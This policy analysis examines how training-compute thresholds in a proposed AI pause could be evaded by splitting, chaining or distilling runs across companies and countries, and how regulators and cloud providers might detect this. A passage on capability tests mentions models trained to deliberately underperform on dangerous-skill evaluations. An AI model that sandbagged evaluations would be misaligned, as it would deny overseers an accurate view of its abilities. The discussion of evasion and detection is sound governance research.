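Majority ownership is the easiest test to apply, since a company can usually work out the answer before it starts training, but it shows no connection here. Lowering the line to 25 percent would connect all three, but the investor could then reduce its stakes to 24 percent. Adding up the stakes of several investors doesn't help much either. The Affiliates Rule can add stakes because every relevant owner is already under restrictions. Two unrelated funds could together own most of Alder and most of Birch without acting together.

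A control test depends on who can make decisions for the company. One seat out of five doesn't give the investor control, but a contract that let it choose Birch's training projects might. The test would also cover a founder who sold most of a company's shares but kept the deciding votes. Its result is harder to predict than that of an ownership test because the regulator has to read the contracts and judge how the people involved behave. For a pre-authorized class, the developer would have to make that judgment about itself.

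Shared staff or code can reveal that separate companies are carrying out one plan. If the same engineers ran all three stages, it would be hard to believe that Birch and Cedar had chosen Alder's checkpoint independently. But engineers change jobs, and thousands of unconnected developers use the same public training software. The evidence would be stronger if the companies shared private code, a data pipeline or a training schedule that covered all three runs. Shared staff or code is more useful as a reason to investigate than as an automatic rule.

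The weights test counts all the compute used to train a model's weights, whichever company did the training. The total would be the full 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP even if the investor didn't exist. Unlike a group-wide count, the test doesn't add together the compute for models that the companies trained separately from scratch. But if Cedar distilled a model from Birch's, the test wouldn't count the compute Birch had used, so the regulator would need a separate rule for distillation.

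Connecting the runs does not show who broke the rule. Cedar crossed the limit, so it is the obvious company to hold responsible if it knew, or could have found out, how much training came before. Alder may have published its checkpoint and never heard of Cedar. If the investor arranged the handovers to stay under the limit, all four might be responsible for structuring, and the case would depend on evidence of that arrangement.

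California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, uses the control test to decide whose revenue to count. It defines an affiliate as a person that controls a developer, is under its control, or shares a controller with it. A frontier developer has extra duties, including publishing a safety framework, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A rich company therefore can't avoid those duties by training its models in a subsidiary with no revenue.

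The law has no matching provision that adds up affiliates' computation. Its threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original training run and later modifications that the developer makes. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar had used 4 × 10^25 operations each. On a narrow reading, Cedar would count only Alder's original run and its own modification, a total of 8 × 10^25, even if the three were affiliates. Including Birch's computation would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

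### Ordinary investment and collaboration

Broad attribution would also connect companies that have no common plan. Large investors often back several competitors: Microsoft, for example, has invested in OpenAI and agreed in 2025 to invest in Anthropic, but few people would call OpenAI and Anthropic one developer. If a shared investor were enough to connect companies, each company's allowance would depend on what its rivals were doing, and they would have to exchange confidential figures to know how much they had left. Competition authorities might object to that.

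Universities would have a similar problem. Three research groups that publish a paper together may share students, code and a small model, then use the model for different projects. Treating them as one developer would discourage the open research that a free tier is supposed to protect. Tracing owners is also expensive, and a small laboratory has fewer lawyers to do it than an exporter of AI chips.

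This is a good argument against treating a shared investor or shared code as sufficient, but a much weaker one against a rule that combines the tests. A regulator could use weights to decide which computation to add together, and ownership and control to decide whom to ask about it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train each other's checkpoints, so their common investor would make no difference. For Cedar, the total computation behind the model would trigger a review, and the investor's role would matter only in deciding whether the companies had planned the chain.

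Attribution can also have a milder consequence than a ban. The National Law Review notes that a minority stake or a control relationship can justify closer checks even where the Affiliates Rule does not apply automatically. A pause could treat such links the same way, by moving a run from the pre-authorized class to individual review. The inspectors could then approve the run if the connection proved harmless.

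Even with the tests combined, a small laboratory that builds on a published checkpoint could lose its exemption because of training that unaffiliated developers did. The regulator could reduce this burden by reviewing such cases quickly.

### Runs in more than one country

The MIRI draft requires each state to prevent forbidden training on its territory and to report runs there that need approval. This works well for a run in one data center, but it is less clear which state is responsible for a run split between data centers in different states.

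Suppose a developer trains one model at sites in two member states, using 6 × 10^21 FLOP at each, and the sites regularly exchange updates. The total is 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, so the run needs approval. If each government looks only at its own site, both will put the work in the free tier and neither will report it. Inspectors could reasonably argue that this is one run, but the draft doesn't make either state responsible for reporting it.

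The safest solution would be to make every host state responsible for the whole run. Each would have to ask the developer about other sites before treating the local part as exempt, and one report could satisfy the duty for all of them. Making only the developer's headquarters state responsible would be simpler, but a developer could move its headquarters or use a shell company. Missing reports are less of a problem when the parts are larger. If two sites each used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, both host states would have to report, and the same technical body would receive the same code and data twice.

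When the parts of a split run are trained in sequence, the first state may not have broken the agreement. A company could legally train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP in a member state, then send the checkpoint to a country outside the agreement and continue training there. The first run is within the limit, and the second country never accepted a limit. To cover this case, the agreement would have to restrict where the weights can go or make member states responsible for what their companies do abroad. Countries already apply some laws to their companies' conduct abroad, such as the American ban on bribing foreign officials.

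Scher and colleagues accept that a pause must eventually include every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer might take a couple of years to catch up. A leading company that moved its staff and weights to a country outside the agreement would already be at the frontier, so the delay could be much shorter than these estimates.

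The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on incentives and pressure to bring in the remaining states. Members could offer security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, or use sanctions, visa bans and controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The draft also allows the coalition to disrupt a project that continues anyway. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to persuade nearly everyone, which is plausible for countries that depend on both for trade. But a state that wanted to profit from hosting forbidden runs would have a reason to hold out, and it could charge more as fewer places allowed them.

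The history of chip export controls supports that concern. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China, according to the National Law Review. Some of the growth in imports came from data centers that sold computing power to Chinese customers. Those countries had not broken an agreement with the United States, since their own laws allowed the business.

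A developer can multiply a per-country limit by using several countries, just as it can multiply a per-company limit by using several companies. The abandoned Diffusion Rule dealt with this in its program for trusted data center operators. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that an operator with the broadest authorization had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. It could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. All those other countries together could therefore hold at most 25 percent, however many the operator used. Members of a pause could set a similar overall limit on the chips they let companies place abroad.

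The new remote-access rule instead applies wherever the chips are, even in countries whose governments have no such law. BIS has also threatened further import and licensing restrictions against countries that help companies evade the rule. This threat gives the United States more leverage over a host country that expects to buy more chips than over one that already has enough for a forbidden run.

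## Rules that add training runs together

A regulator has to decide which computation to add up before comparing the total with a threshold, regardless of who trains the model or in which country. It could count each run alone, everything one developer trains in a year, every run that contributed to a model's weights, or those runs plus part of the computation that went into any teacher model. Each choice stops some of the tactics, but most also restrict people who weren't trying to avoid regulation.

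### Four counts

The MIRI draft assesses each training run separately. This is the easiest method to apply, because a developer needs only the plan for its next run, but it misses nearly every tactic that uses more than one run.

A yearly compute total for each developer covers sequences and chains of training runs that stay inside one company. It also covers distillation when the same company trains both teacher and student. A developer could still spread the work over two calendar years. Measuring over any twelve consecutive months stops developers from splitting work around New Year, but not from spreading it over a longer period. A yearly total is hardest on organizations that train many unrelated models. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP a year and a university runs forty projects of 3 × 10^22 FLOP each. Its total of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds the limit, although each project uses only 3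 percent of it.

Some current proposals for slowing AI also count computation by company, but they restrict the share that goes to each type of work instead of the total. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computation in a database by type of work, measured in GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). In its example, capabilities research falls from 66 percent of a company's computation to 20 percent. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies spend at least 70 percent of their computation on serving outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research.

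A share doesn't limit the size of any model. A company with 500,000 H100s that kept 20 percent for capabilities research would have 100,000 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours at full rated speed. This is acceptable in proposals meant to slow the frontier, but a pause would also need a limit on models. AI Futures Project points out that a "customer" could also get around the shares by using the outside share to generate training data and sending it back to the company. The proposed remedy is for companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

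A lineage count includes every run that helped produce a model's final weights, whichever company did it and however long ago. Models that predate a pause need special treatment, because the 4 × 10^24 FLOP behind DeepSeek-R1, for example, would rule out any further training of that model. The regulator could set the count for such models to zero on the day the pause begins, then allow each line of descendants a total of 10^23 FLOP. This would keep the MIRI draft's lower limit for old models but apply it to whole chains of runs.

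| Count | Tactics it catches | Tactics it misses | Innocent work it also catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run alone | Parallel splitting, if the rule treats linked sites as one run | Sequences, chains, merging, distillation | Large models for harmless purposes |
| One developer in a year | Sequences, chains and distillation inside one company | Handovers between companies, waiting a year, outside teachers | Many small, unrelated models |
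| Lineage | Sequences, chains, merging, expansion, handovers between affiliates | Distillation into a new model | Small laboratories that build on published models |
| Lineage plus part of the teacher | The same tactics and distillation | Teachers that the developer conceals | Students of popular open models |

For a pause on models above a certain size, lineage is the best starting point because it measures what went into the model. Its main drawback is record-keeping, since anyone who publishes weights would also have to state how much computation was used to produce them.

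### Adding the teacher

One way to write the broadest count is:

L(m) = own FLOP + ancestors' FLOP (each once) + w × L(teacher)

This formula is an illustration, and no law uses it. L(m) is the total for model m that the regulator compares with the threshold. The ancestors are the earlier runs that m's weights descend from. The factor w, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the teacher's own total to include.

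Counting each run only once matters when branches are merged. The earlier Branch-Train-MiX example had six runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each: one for the seed model, four for the specialists trained from it, and one for the final combined model. The total is 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP. If the regulator added up each specialist's lineage separately and then added the final run, it would count the seed model four times and get 8.1 × 10^22.

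Suppose a developer trains a student from scratch with 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The teacher's training used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about what MIRI estimates for gpt-oss-120B.

| w | Added for the teacher | L(student) | Against a limit of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 × 10^23 | Below |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^24 | Above |
| 1 | 5 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Nearly six times the limit |

The student crosses the limit if the weight w is above 0.04, so the result depends on the choice of w, and there is little evidence to guide that choice. By Busbridge and colleagues' results, an inefficiently trained teacher would raise L without helping the student more than a teacher that reached the same loss with less compute. The formula also adds the same amount whether the teacher generated a thousand tokens or a trillion, so it would need a fixed token exemption to spare small projects.

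Large teachers cause a worse problem. Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train. At w = 0.1, every student of that model would start at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the limit.

Pistillo and Villalobos instead recommend allowing for a saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses another model. A regulator could do this by multiplying the student's own FLOP by ten. The student in the table would then count as 8 × 10^24, well over the limit. A hobbyist's student trained with 10^20 FLOP would count as 10^21 and stay in the free tier, whereas the formula with w = 0.1 would put it at 5 × 10^23. Multiplying is fairer to small students, but it probably overcounts large ones, because a teacher helps less as the student's own training compute grows.

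With a low weight, earlier training also counts for less with each generation. In the five rounds of distillation and reinforcement learning described earlier, each model taught the next and each round used 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, for a total of 9 × 10^22. With w = 0.1, L for the last model is only 2.0 × 10^22, barely more than its own training, and even w = 0.5 gives just 3.5 × 10^22. Chains like this need a weight near 1, which would be absurd for hobbyists who train on a public model's outputs. The regulator could use w = 1 for teachers that the developer or its affiliates trained after the pause began, and a low weight or a multiplier for teachers trained by others.

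### How the EU counts

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train it is above 10^25 FLOP. Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this total includes computation used for activities and methods intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment.

The recital covers more than a model's lineage, since it also mentions generating synthetic data, but a company has to work out which activities were "intended to enhance" the model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) tried to define "cumulative" in a way that a company can calculate. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

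Under their proposal, a company asks two questions about any computation:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for that particular model, which depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. The second question matters most for reinforcement learning and similar methods. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took only 10^11. A rule that counted only parameter updates would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation. The search counts under the second question because the program chose moves that suited its own current level of play, and those moves would have been much less useful for training another model.

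Erben and colleagues treat reusable data differently. When the Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 405B, it collected answers from several models, had another model grade them, and paired better answers with worse ones. Other developers could train on the same pairs, so Erben and colleagues leave out the computation that produced them, much as they would for a standard dataset.

This makes it easy to reduce the compute counted for distillation. The examples of computation that counts include a teacher that supplies output probabilities. For the student described earlier, with 8 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, running the teacher adds 8 × 10^22 FLOP, for a total of about 9 × 10^22. If the teacher instead writes text that the developer saves and reuses, only the student's 9.6 × 10^21 counts, which is below the 10^22 limit of the MIRI draft's free tier. The boundary is also hard to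 justify in principle, because a developer can also save a teacher's probabilities on a fixed text and use them for a second student.

The two questions do settle whether a company must count training lost to a hardware failure. It doesn't have to, because the lost updates never reach the final model.

Merged models are hard to fit into these rules. Erben and colleagues warn that adding up the computation used to train two models independently overstates how capable the merged model is, because capabilities don't grow in proportion to the total. Some companies routinely merge parallel branches of their own training, so a strict count could discourage a useful technique. A regulator could avoid that by sending merged models to individual review if they exceed the limit only when all the computation is counted.

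Companies would also have to calculate the total in two ways, once from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, and once from the model's size and the amount of training data. Across 23 models, the two methods differed by an average factor of 1.4. Erben and colleagues would take the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures' product. If a company's formula gives 9 × 10^23 FLOP and its hardware records give 1.26 × 10^24, the result is 1.06 × 10^24. Such a difference might bring extra paperwork under the EU's rules, but under a pause with a limit of 10^24 it decides whether the model is legal. The regulator should therefore specify one method in advance or make developers leave a margin below the limit.

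Operations that together make up less than 20 percent of the total would be exempt from detailed tracking, unless the regulator asked about them. Erben and colleagues chose this cutoff because it is slightly above the typical measurement error. In the worst case, a model that counts as 10^24 FLOP has actually used 1.25 × 10^24. That error is tolerable once, but if each company in a chain left out its own additions because they were less than 20 percent of the new total, ten companies could multiply the computation by more than nine. The 20 percent limit therefore has to apply to the whole lineage.

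### Better algorithms

Even with a perfect record of every run, a regulator would still count a FLOP in 2028 as equal to a FLOP in 2026. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the regulator would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability constant.

| Years after the limit is set | What 10^24 FLOP would be worth at the start | Limit that keeps capability the same |
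|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

After a little over four years, the limit on new models would fall to 10^22 FLOP, below which the MIRI draft requires no report.

The threefold rate may be out of date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in a review that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some of that speedup could have come from using more chips rather than from better algorithms. But if algorithmic progress doubled its pace, the yearly factor would rise from three to nine, and the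 limit would have to fall to 10^22 in about two years. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027. A pause would presumably slow algorithmic progress by leaving researchers less computation for experiments, though nobody knows by how much.

Better data can have the same effect as a better algorithm. Erben and colleagues cite research on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics on which models once needed around 34 billion parameters to score 80 percent. Researchers raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45 to 68 percent by fine-tuning it on high-quality synthetic data, using about 2 percent as much computation as its original training. Small models still seem to be worse than large ones at reasoning across many subjects, so this example is stronger evidence about narrow skills than about general ability.

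A regulator could try to correct the count by giving later computation more weight. At the threefold rate, 10^23 FLOP spent two years into a pause would count as 9 × 10^23. This would help with chains that last several years, but it would apply the same factor to a leading company with secret methods and a university using old public software. Measuring each technique separately would require training models with and without it, which Erben and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive unless the authorities fund the experiments.

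They also recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. That makes sense for their purpose of picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, since the most advanced models keep getting larger. A pause is meant to keep capabilities below a fixed level, so it can't simply copy a threshold that rises as the most advanced models grow.

### More computation at the time of use

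A developer can also train a smaller model and let it compute for longer when it answers. As already described, this can reduce training computation roughly a hundredfold. Pistillo and Villalobos also give a more extreme example for mathematics and coding, in which using 100,000 to a million times as much computation per answer reduces the training computation needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

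Taken at face value, the hundredfold saving means that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 by using up to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer. Suppose the smaller model has 91 billion parameters, roughly what the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule suggests. An ordinary answer of 2,000 tokens takes about 3.7 × 10^14 FLOP:

- At 1,000 times that amount, one H100 needs about six minutes at full rated speed.
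- At a million times, sixteen H100s need about six and a half hours.

Chips usually run far below their rated speed when generating text, so the real times would be longer. Even if they were ten times longer, a small unmonitored cluster could finish the larger calculation in under three days. That is much too slow and expensive for a public chatbot with millions of users, but practical for a laboratory working on one important research problem.

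Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators take this computation into account. It is hard to include in a count of training computation, because the same weights can answer one question briefly and another at great length, and the user may decide which. The training limit could include a safety margin for heavy use. If the margin were the full factor of 100, the MIRI draft's limit on new models would drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, which would eliminate the middle band. A limit on the computation available for each task would be more precise, but inspectors would have to monitor the use of models as well as their training.

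The count by Erben and colleagues includes some of this computation. When a model generates attempts for its own reinforcement learning, those attempts depend on its current state, so they count under the second question. But if a developer pays for long calculations, saves the answers as ordinary text and trains a different model on them, the count again excludes the computation that produced those answers.

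### Approved techniques and designation

Adding up FLOP doesn't capture these gains, so drafters also need rules that don't depend on the total. The AI Technique Whitelist in the MIRI draft addresses better algorithms. A developer that invents a more efficient training method can't use it until the technical body adds it to the list, so a slow update delays the developer rather than letting it get ahead of the regulator.

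The list is only as precise as its descriptions, though. If it approves a broad family of optimizers, it may already allow a much better optimizer from that family. Better training data may not look like a new technique. The list also doesn't stop developers from splitting or chaining runs that each use approved methods, and nobody reviews code in the free tier. Making the list a condition of the pre-authorized class would at least make using an unapproved method a violation, even if inspectors found out later.

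The EU has another backstop in Article 51, which lets the regulator classify a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact. Erben and colleagues argue that the threshold therefore doesn't have to be perfect. Their argument is reasonable for a law that imposes duties on models people intend to sell. But the backstop is weaker protection during a pause, because the regulator can classify a model this way only after someone has built it and the regulator has learned what it can do.

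A pause could make designation more effective by extending it to models derived from the designated one. Once the regulator designated a model, any run that started from its weights or deliberately used its outputs as training data would leave the pre-authorized class and need individual approval. This could stop a chain after the second or third run, however small the runs were. The rule would work best while the weights were still inside one company, since a regulator can't easily find every copy of a published model.

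### Capability limits

On 30 November 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies proposed limits based on what models can do. One of them, Amodei, wants an agency to set capability thresholds, which he includes under "pacing the frontier", the last of his five principles for legislation. According to UA.News, he also described limiting the computation that companies use to advance capabilities, but he prefers the thresholds.

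In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI can surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They think the test at the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can observe and understand what a model is doing. They don't specify who would enforce the limits, and they accept that interpreting the standards will take some judgment.

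Capability limits would cover every tactic if the tests worked, because a dangerous model would fail however its developer had trained it. Better algorithms and distillation would provide no escape. But the limits need a measure, and Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, alongside other evaluations. The usual form is log-perplexity, the average over N tokens of a text that the model hasn't seen before:

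log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct next token)

Lower scores are better. Pachocki made the case for this measure a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives scores for several OpenAI models. The probabilities in the table are geometric averages and assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
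|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but possibly transformative |

He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before crossing it. He expects further transformative abilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't formally propose that range as the limit.

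Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and to relate to real tasks, that nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and that small improvements near that floor may represent large gains in intelligence. The most important weakness for structuring is that perplexity does not measure progress outside pre-training. For example, chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps, greatly increases its abilities without reducing its perplexity.

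A developer could put a permitted base model through twenty rounds of reinforcement learning without approaching a perplexity limit, but a lineage count would include the FLOP from all twenty. A better pre-training algorithm lowers perplexity without adding any FLOP, so only the perplexity measure would reflect it. A pause that used both measures would cover more than either one alone, but it would still miss computation at the time of use.

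Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several tracking measures. He quotes Tenobrus, whom he identifies as being at METR. Tenobrus doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric for pacing but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration.

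OpenAI's figures can't yet serve as a legal standard. They measure how well its models predict the company's internal codebase, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, notes that outsiders can't verify them. A regulator would need its own secret test text, covering enough subjects that a developer couldn't get a harmless-looking score by leaving one out of the training data. It would also have to adjust for the different ways models divide text into tokens, for instance by measuring loss per character. The measurements would have to be precise, because the model at 0.76 is only 0.06 above the upper end of Pachocki's range.

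Tests of practical skills would fill some of the gap after pre-training. AI Futures Project suggests a combined index of many benchmarks, including some private ones. A company might train its model to deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous skills, but the project thinks auditors could often detect this by fine-tuning the model on the relevant tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. The fine-tuned copy would need the same precautions as any other dangerous set of weights.

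A developer can't use any of these tests to check, before a run begins, whether the run qualifies for a pre-authorized class. But the results could determine how the developer may use the weights afterward. A class might let a developer finish a run but forbid using the new model as a starting point or teacher for another model until someone has tested it.

The companies are already discussing delays of this kind. UA.News reports that Amodei wants companies to wait an initial period of about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before using its own models for capabilities research. AI Futures Project suggests allowing AI research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier. These rules are meant to slow the use of AI to develop AI, but they would also slow a developer that trained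 each model on the outputs of the last. With a nine-month wait, five generations would take at least three years, and the regulator could test each model before the developer used it to train the next.

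## Detecting structured training

To apply any rule that adds runs together, a regulator has to find the runs and learn which ones built on which. If a developer leaves some out of its reports, the regulator needs evidence from someone else, such as the company that rented out the chips, an inspector or an employee.

### What cloud providers can see

Seferis and Fist propose using records that cloud providers mostly keep already. A customer has to tell the provider how many machines it wants, what kind and for how long. While the customer's job runs, the provider monitors the traffic between machines, the data entering and leaving the cluster and the electricity it uses. Some providers also track how busy each chip is. Providers don't look at the customer's code, training data or settings, because that would breach the customer's privacy.

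From these records, the provider works out three figures for each job and compares each with a limit:

- total operations
- speed, in operations per second
- bandwidth, meaning how fast the machines can send data to one another

A job counts as training if it reaches all three limits or if the customer declares it as training. A job that reaches only one or two is "potentially training", and the provider ignores a job that reaches none. The limit on operations has to be far below the legal threshold, because several small jobs may be parts of one large one. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24.

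The provider then adds up the operations in a single customer's suspect jobs that ran one after another. It does the same for suspect jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and for combinations of the two. If a total reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed reaches the speed limit, the provider refers the customer for inspection.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a customer runs 200 jobs of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in sequence. No job reaches the 10^24 limit, but jobs of that size normally run on clusters with fast connections, so each one counts as potential training because of its bandwidth alone. Their total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds the threshold, so an inspector visits. Developers can disguise workloads, but Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can only add activity to a job and so can't bring the job below the limits.

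The method assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that all of them keep the records and check their customers' identities. It also assumes that they report large jobs to each other or to a central body, perhaps under ID numbers instead of names. This sharing barely exists yet, and the obstacles are mostly political. The last assumption is that a developer wants its model within about 18 months. The method aims to make secret training take three years or more, by which time the frontier should have moved on.

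Seferis and Fist admit that detection fails if the parts of a run barely communicate, because the provider has nothing to connect them by. The problem gets worse if each part can be small. They thought that low-communication training, in which sites exchange updates only occasionally, would still move enough data to notice, even after a thousandfold reduction. Covenant-72B has since reached a reduction of about 4,400-fold. The compression figures given earlier imply that each site sent roughly 2 gigabytes per exchange, about every 20 minutes. A provider could still see that traffic if it looked, but it is not much for a data center.

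Seferis and Fist argue step by step that the method should catch each kind of structuring, but nobody has tested it on real or simulated job records, so its detection and false-alarm rates haven't been measured. Some public records of cloud jobs exist, but they aren't representative of frontier training.

The calculation also starts from one customer's identity, so if two shell customers each do half of a sequence, it produces two separate totals. Shared reports help only if the identity checks reveal the common owner. A central body could look for data passing between different customers, but the published procedure doesn't include that step. Erben and colleagues, who suggest similar checks for the EU, concede that a determined developer might evade them by dividing its work among providers. They add that a provider's records are less useful when the provider and the developer belong to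 the same company. This applies to some of the largest developers, such as Google, which train in their own data centers.

### Lower limits and slower progress

Seferis and Fist designed their method for reporting rules on frontier models. A pause would set much lower limits, and several parts of the method don't adapt well to them.

The speed limit is the clearest case, because it has to be low enough that nobody can finish a forbidden model in under three years without reaching it. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, that is about 10^18 operations per second, or about 1,070 H100s at full rated speed. For the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, it is about eleven H100s, so any customer who rented that many would need an inspection. The assumption about providers fails too, since 1,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in twelve days and far more than ten companies can supply that many.

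A pause would also give developers more time. The two-year limit on a sensible training run in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman's study for MIRI, comes from a formula:

T = 1 / (g_hardware + g_software + g_investment)

Each g is a continuous yearly growth rate, the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. At present, chip performance for the same price grows 1.37-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency 3-fold and spending 3.5-fold. The rates add up to 2.67, so T is about four and a half months. For a pause, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6 percent in hardware, 50 percent in software and 3 percent in investment, which makes T two years. A pause that slows research more gives an evader more time. If it held software growth to 20 percent, T would be 3.7 years, and a three-year delay would no longer protect anyone because the illegal model would still be worth finishing.

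The method also adds up a customer's consecutive jobs without checking whether later jobs used the weights from earlier ones. In practice, this produces a total per customer, which is unfair in the same way to a university that runs forty separate projects. The provider can't easily do better without looking inside the jobs.

### False alarms

Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed cases. They reason that only a few companies can pay for frontier training, so some unnecessary inspections would be a small burden. But limits low enough for a pause would cover many more customers.

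The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in one year, 10,000 customers rent enough computation for the method to cover them, and ten of them are structuring. The method flags 90 percent of those who are structuring and 2 percent of those who aren't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structuring | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not structuring | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |

Only 9 of the 209 flagged customers, about 4 percent, have done anything wrong, even though the test is right 98 percent of the time. Almost all the customers are innocent, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

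For comparison, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites at most 18 times a year under their last arms treaty. At that pace, 209 visits would take more than eleven years. The regulator would need a cheaper check before inspections, such as asking each flagged customer which checkpoint every job started from and comparing the answers with the provider's records. If that check cleared 95 percent of the innocent customers and wrongly cleared one of the nine guilty ones, 18 cases would remain, eight of them guilty. An inspectorate could handle 18 cases, but the two stages together would have missed two guilty customers.

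The 2 percent figure is probably optimistic. The method examines every stretch of time between a customer's first and last jobs, so a customer who rents chips for years has many chances to trigger an alarm.

### Runs just below the limit

A regulator could also look for patterns across all developers. When a rule applies above a limit, cases often pile up just below it, which economists call bunching. They measure it by fitting a smooth curve to the counts well away from the limit and comparing the actual count just below the limit with the curve.

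In French labor law, for example, many duties, such as setting up a works council, begin when a company has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just under 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. From the distribution of firm sizes, it estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor.

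France has enough small firms to draw a reliable curve, but there are far fewer large AI runs. Suppose a regulator would normally expect four runs a year between 80 and 100 percent of a limit, and finds seven. If runs occur independently, chance alone would produce seven or more about 11 percent of the time. If the regulator expected 400 and found 700, it could rule out chance. The regulator also has no good way to know how many runs to expect, because developers choose budgets for their own reasons and each generation of chips changes those budgets. In the free tier of the MIRI draft, nobody reports runs, so the regulator would have no data to plot.

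Even strong bunching wouldn't prove structuring. A French firm that stops hiring at 49 employees has obeyed the law, and so has a laboratory that makes its model smaller to fit the class. A developer that is splitting a run can also avoid the bunching entirely by keeping each part at 30 percent of the limit. Bunching is therefore better evidence about the rule than about any developer. Heavy bunching means the limit is changing what developers do, and inspectors should check whether later training builds on the small runs.

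### Does distributed training defeat thresholds?

Cloud records and run statistics are of little use if the hardware is scattered over sites that the regulator doesn't know about. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that this could undermine compute thresholds altogether. He was discussing proposals, around the time of SB 1047, to make data centers verify the identity of customers who rent enough computation to train a large model. He thought anyone who wanted to avoid the check could tell from the threshold exactly how to do it, by dividing the run among enough facilities to stay below the limit at each. He expected methods of decentralized training to improve, since large companies, startups, universities and Chinese laboratories would all benefit from better ones.

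Ball acknowledged that he didn't know whether a run could span data centers with different owners or different types of chip, and he wasn't very worried about the leading companies. Later work has resolved some of this uncertainty in favor of his argument. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, and Google has shown that one run can mix types of chip.

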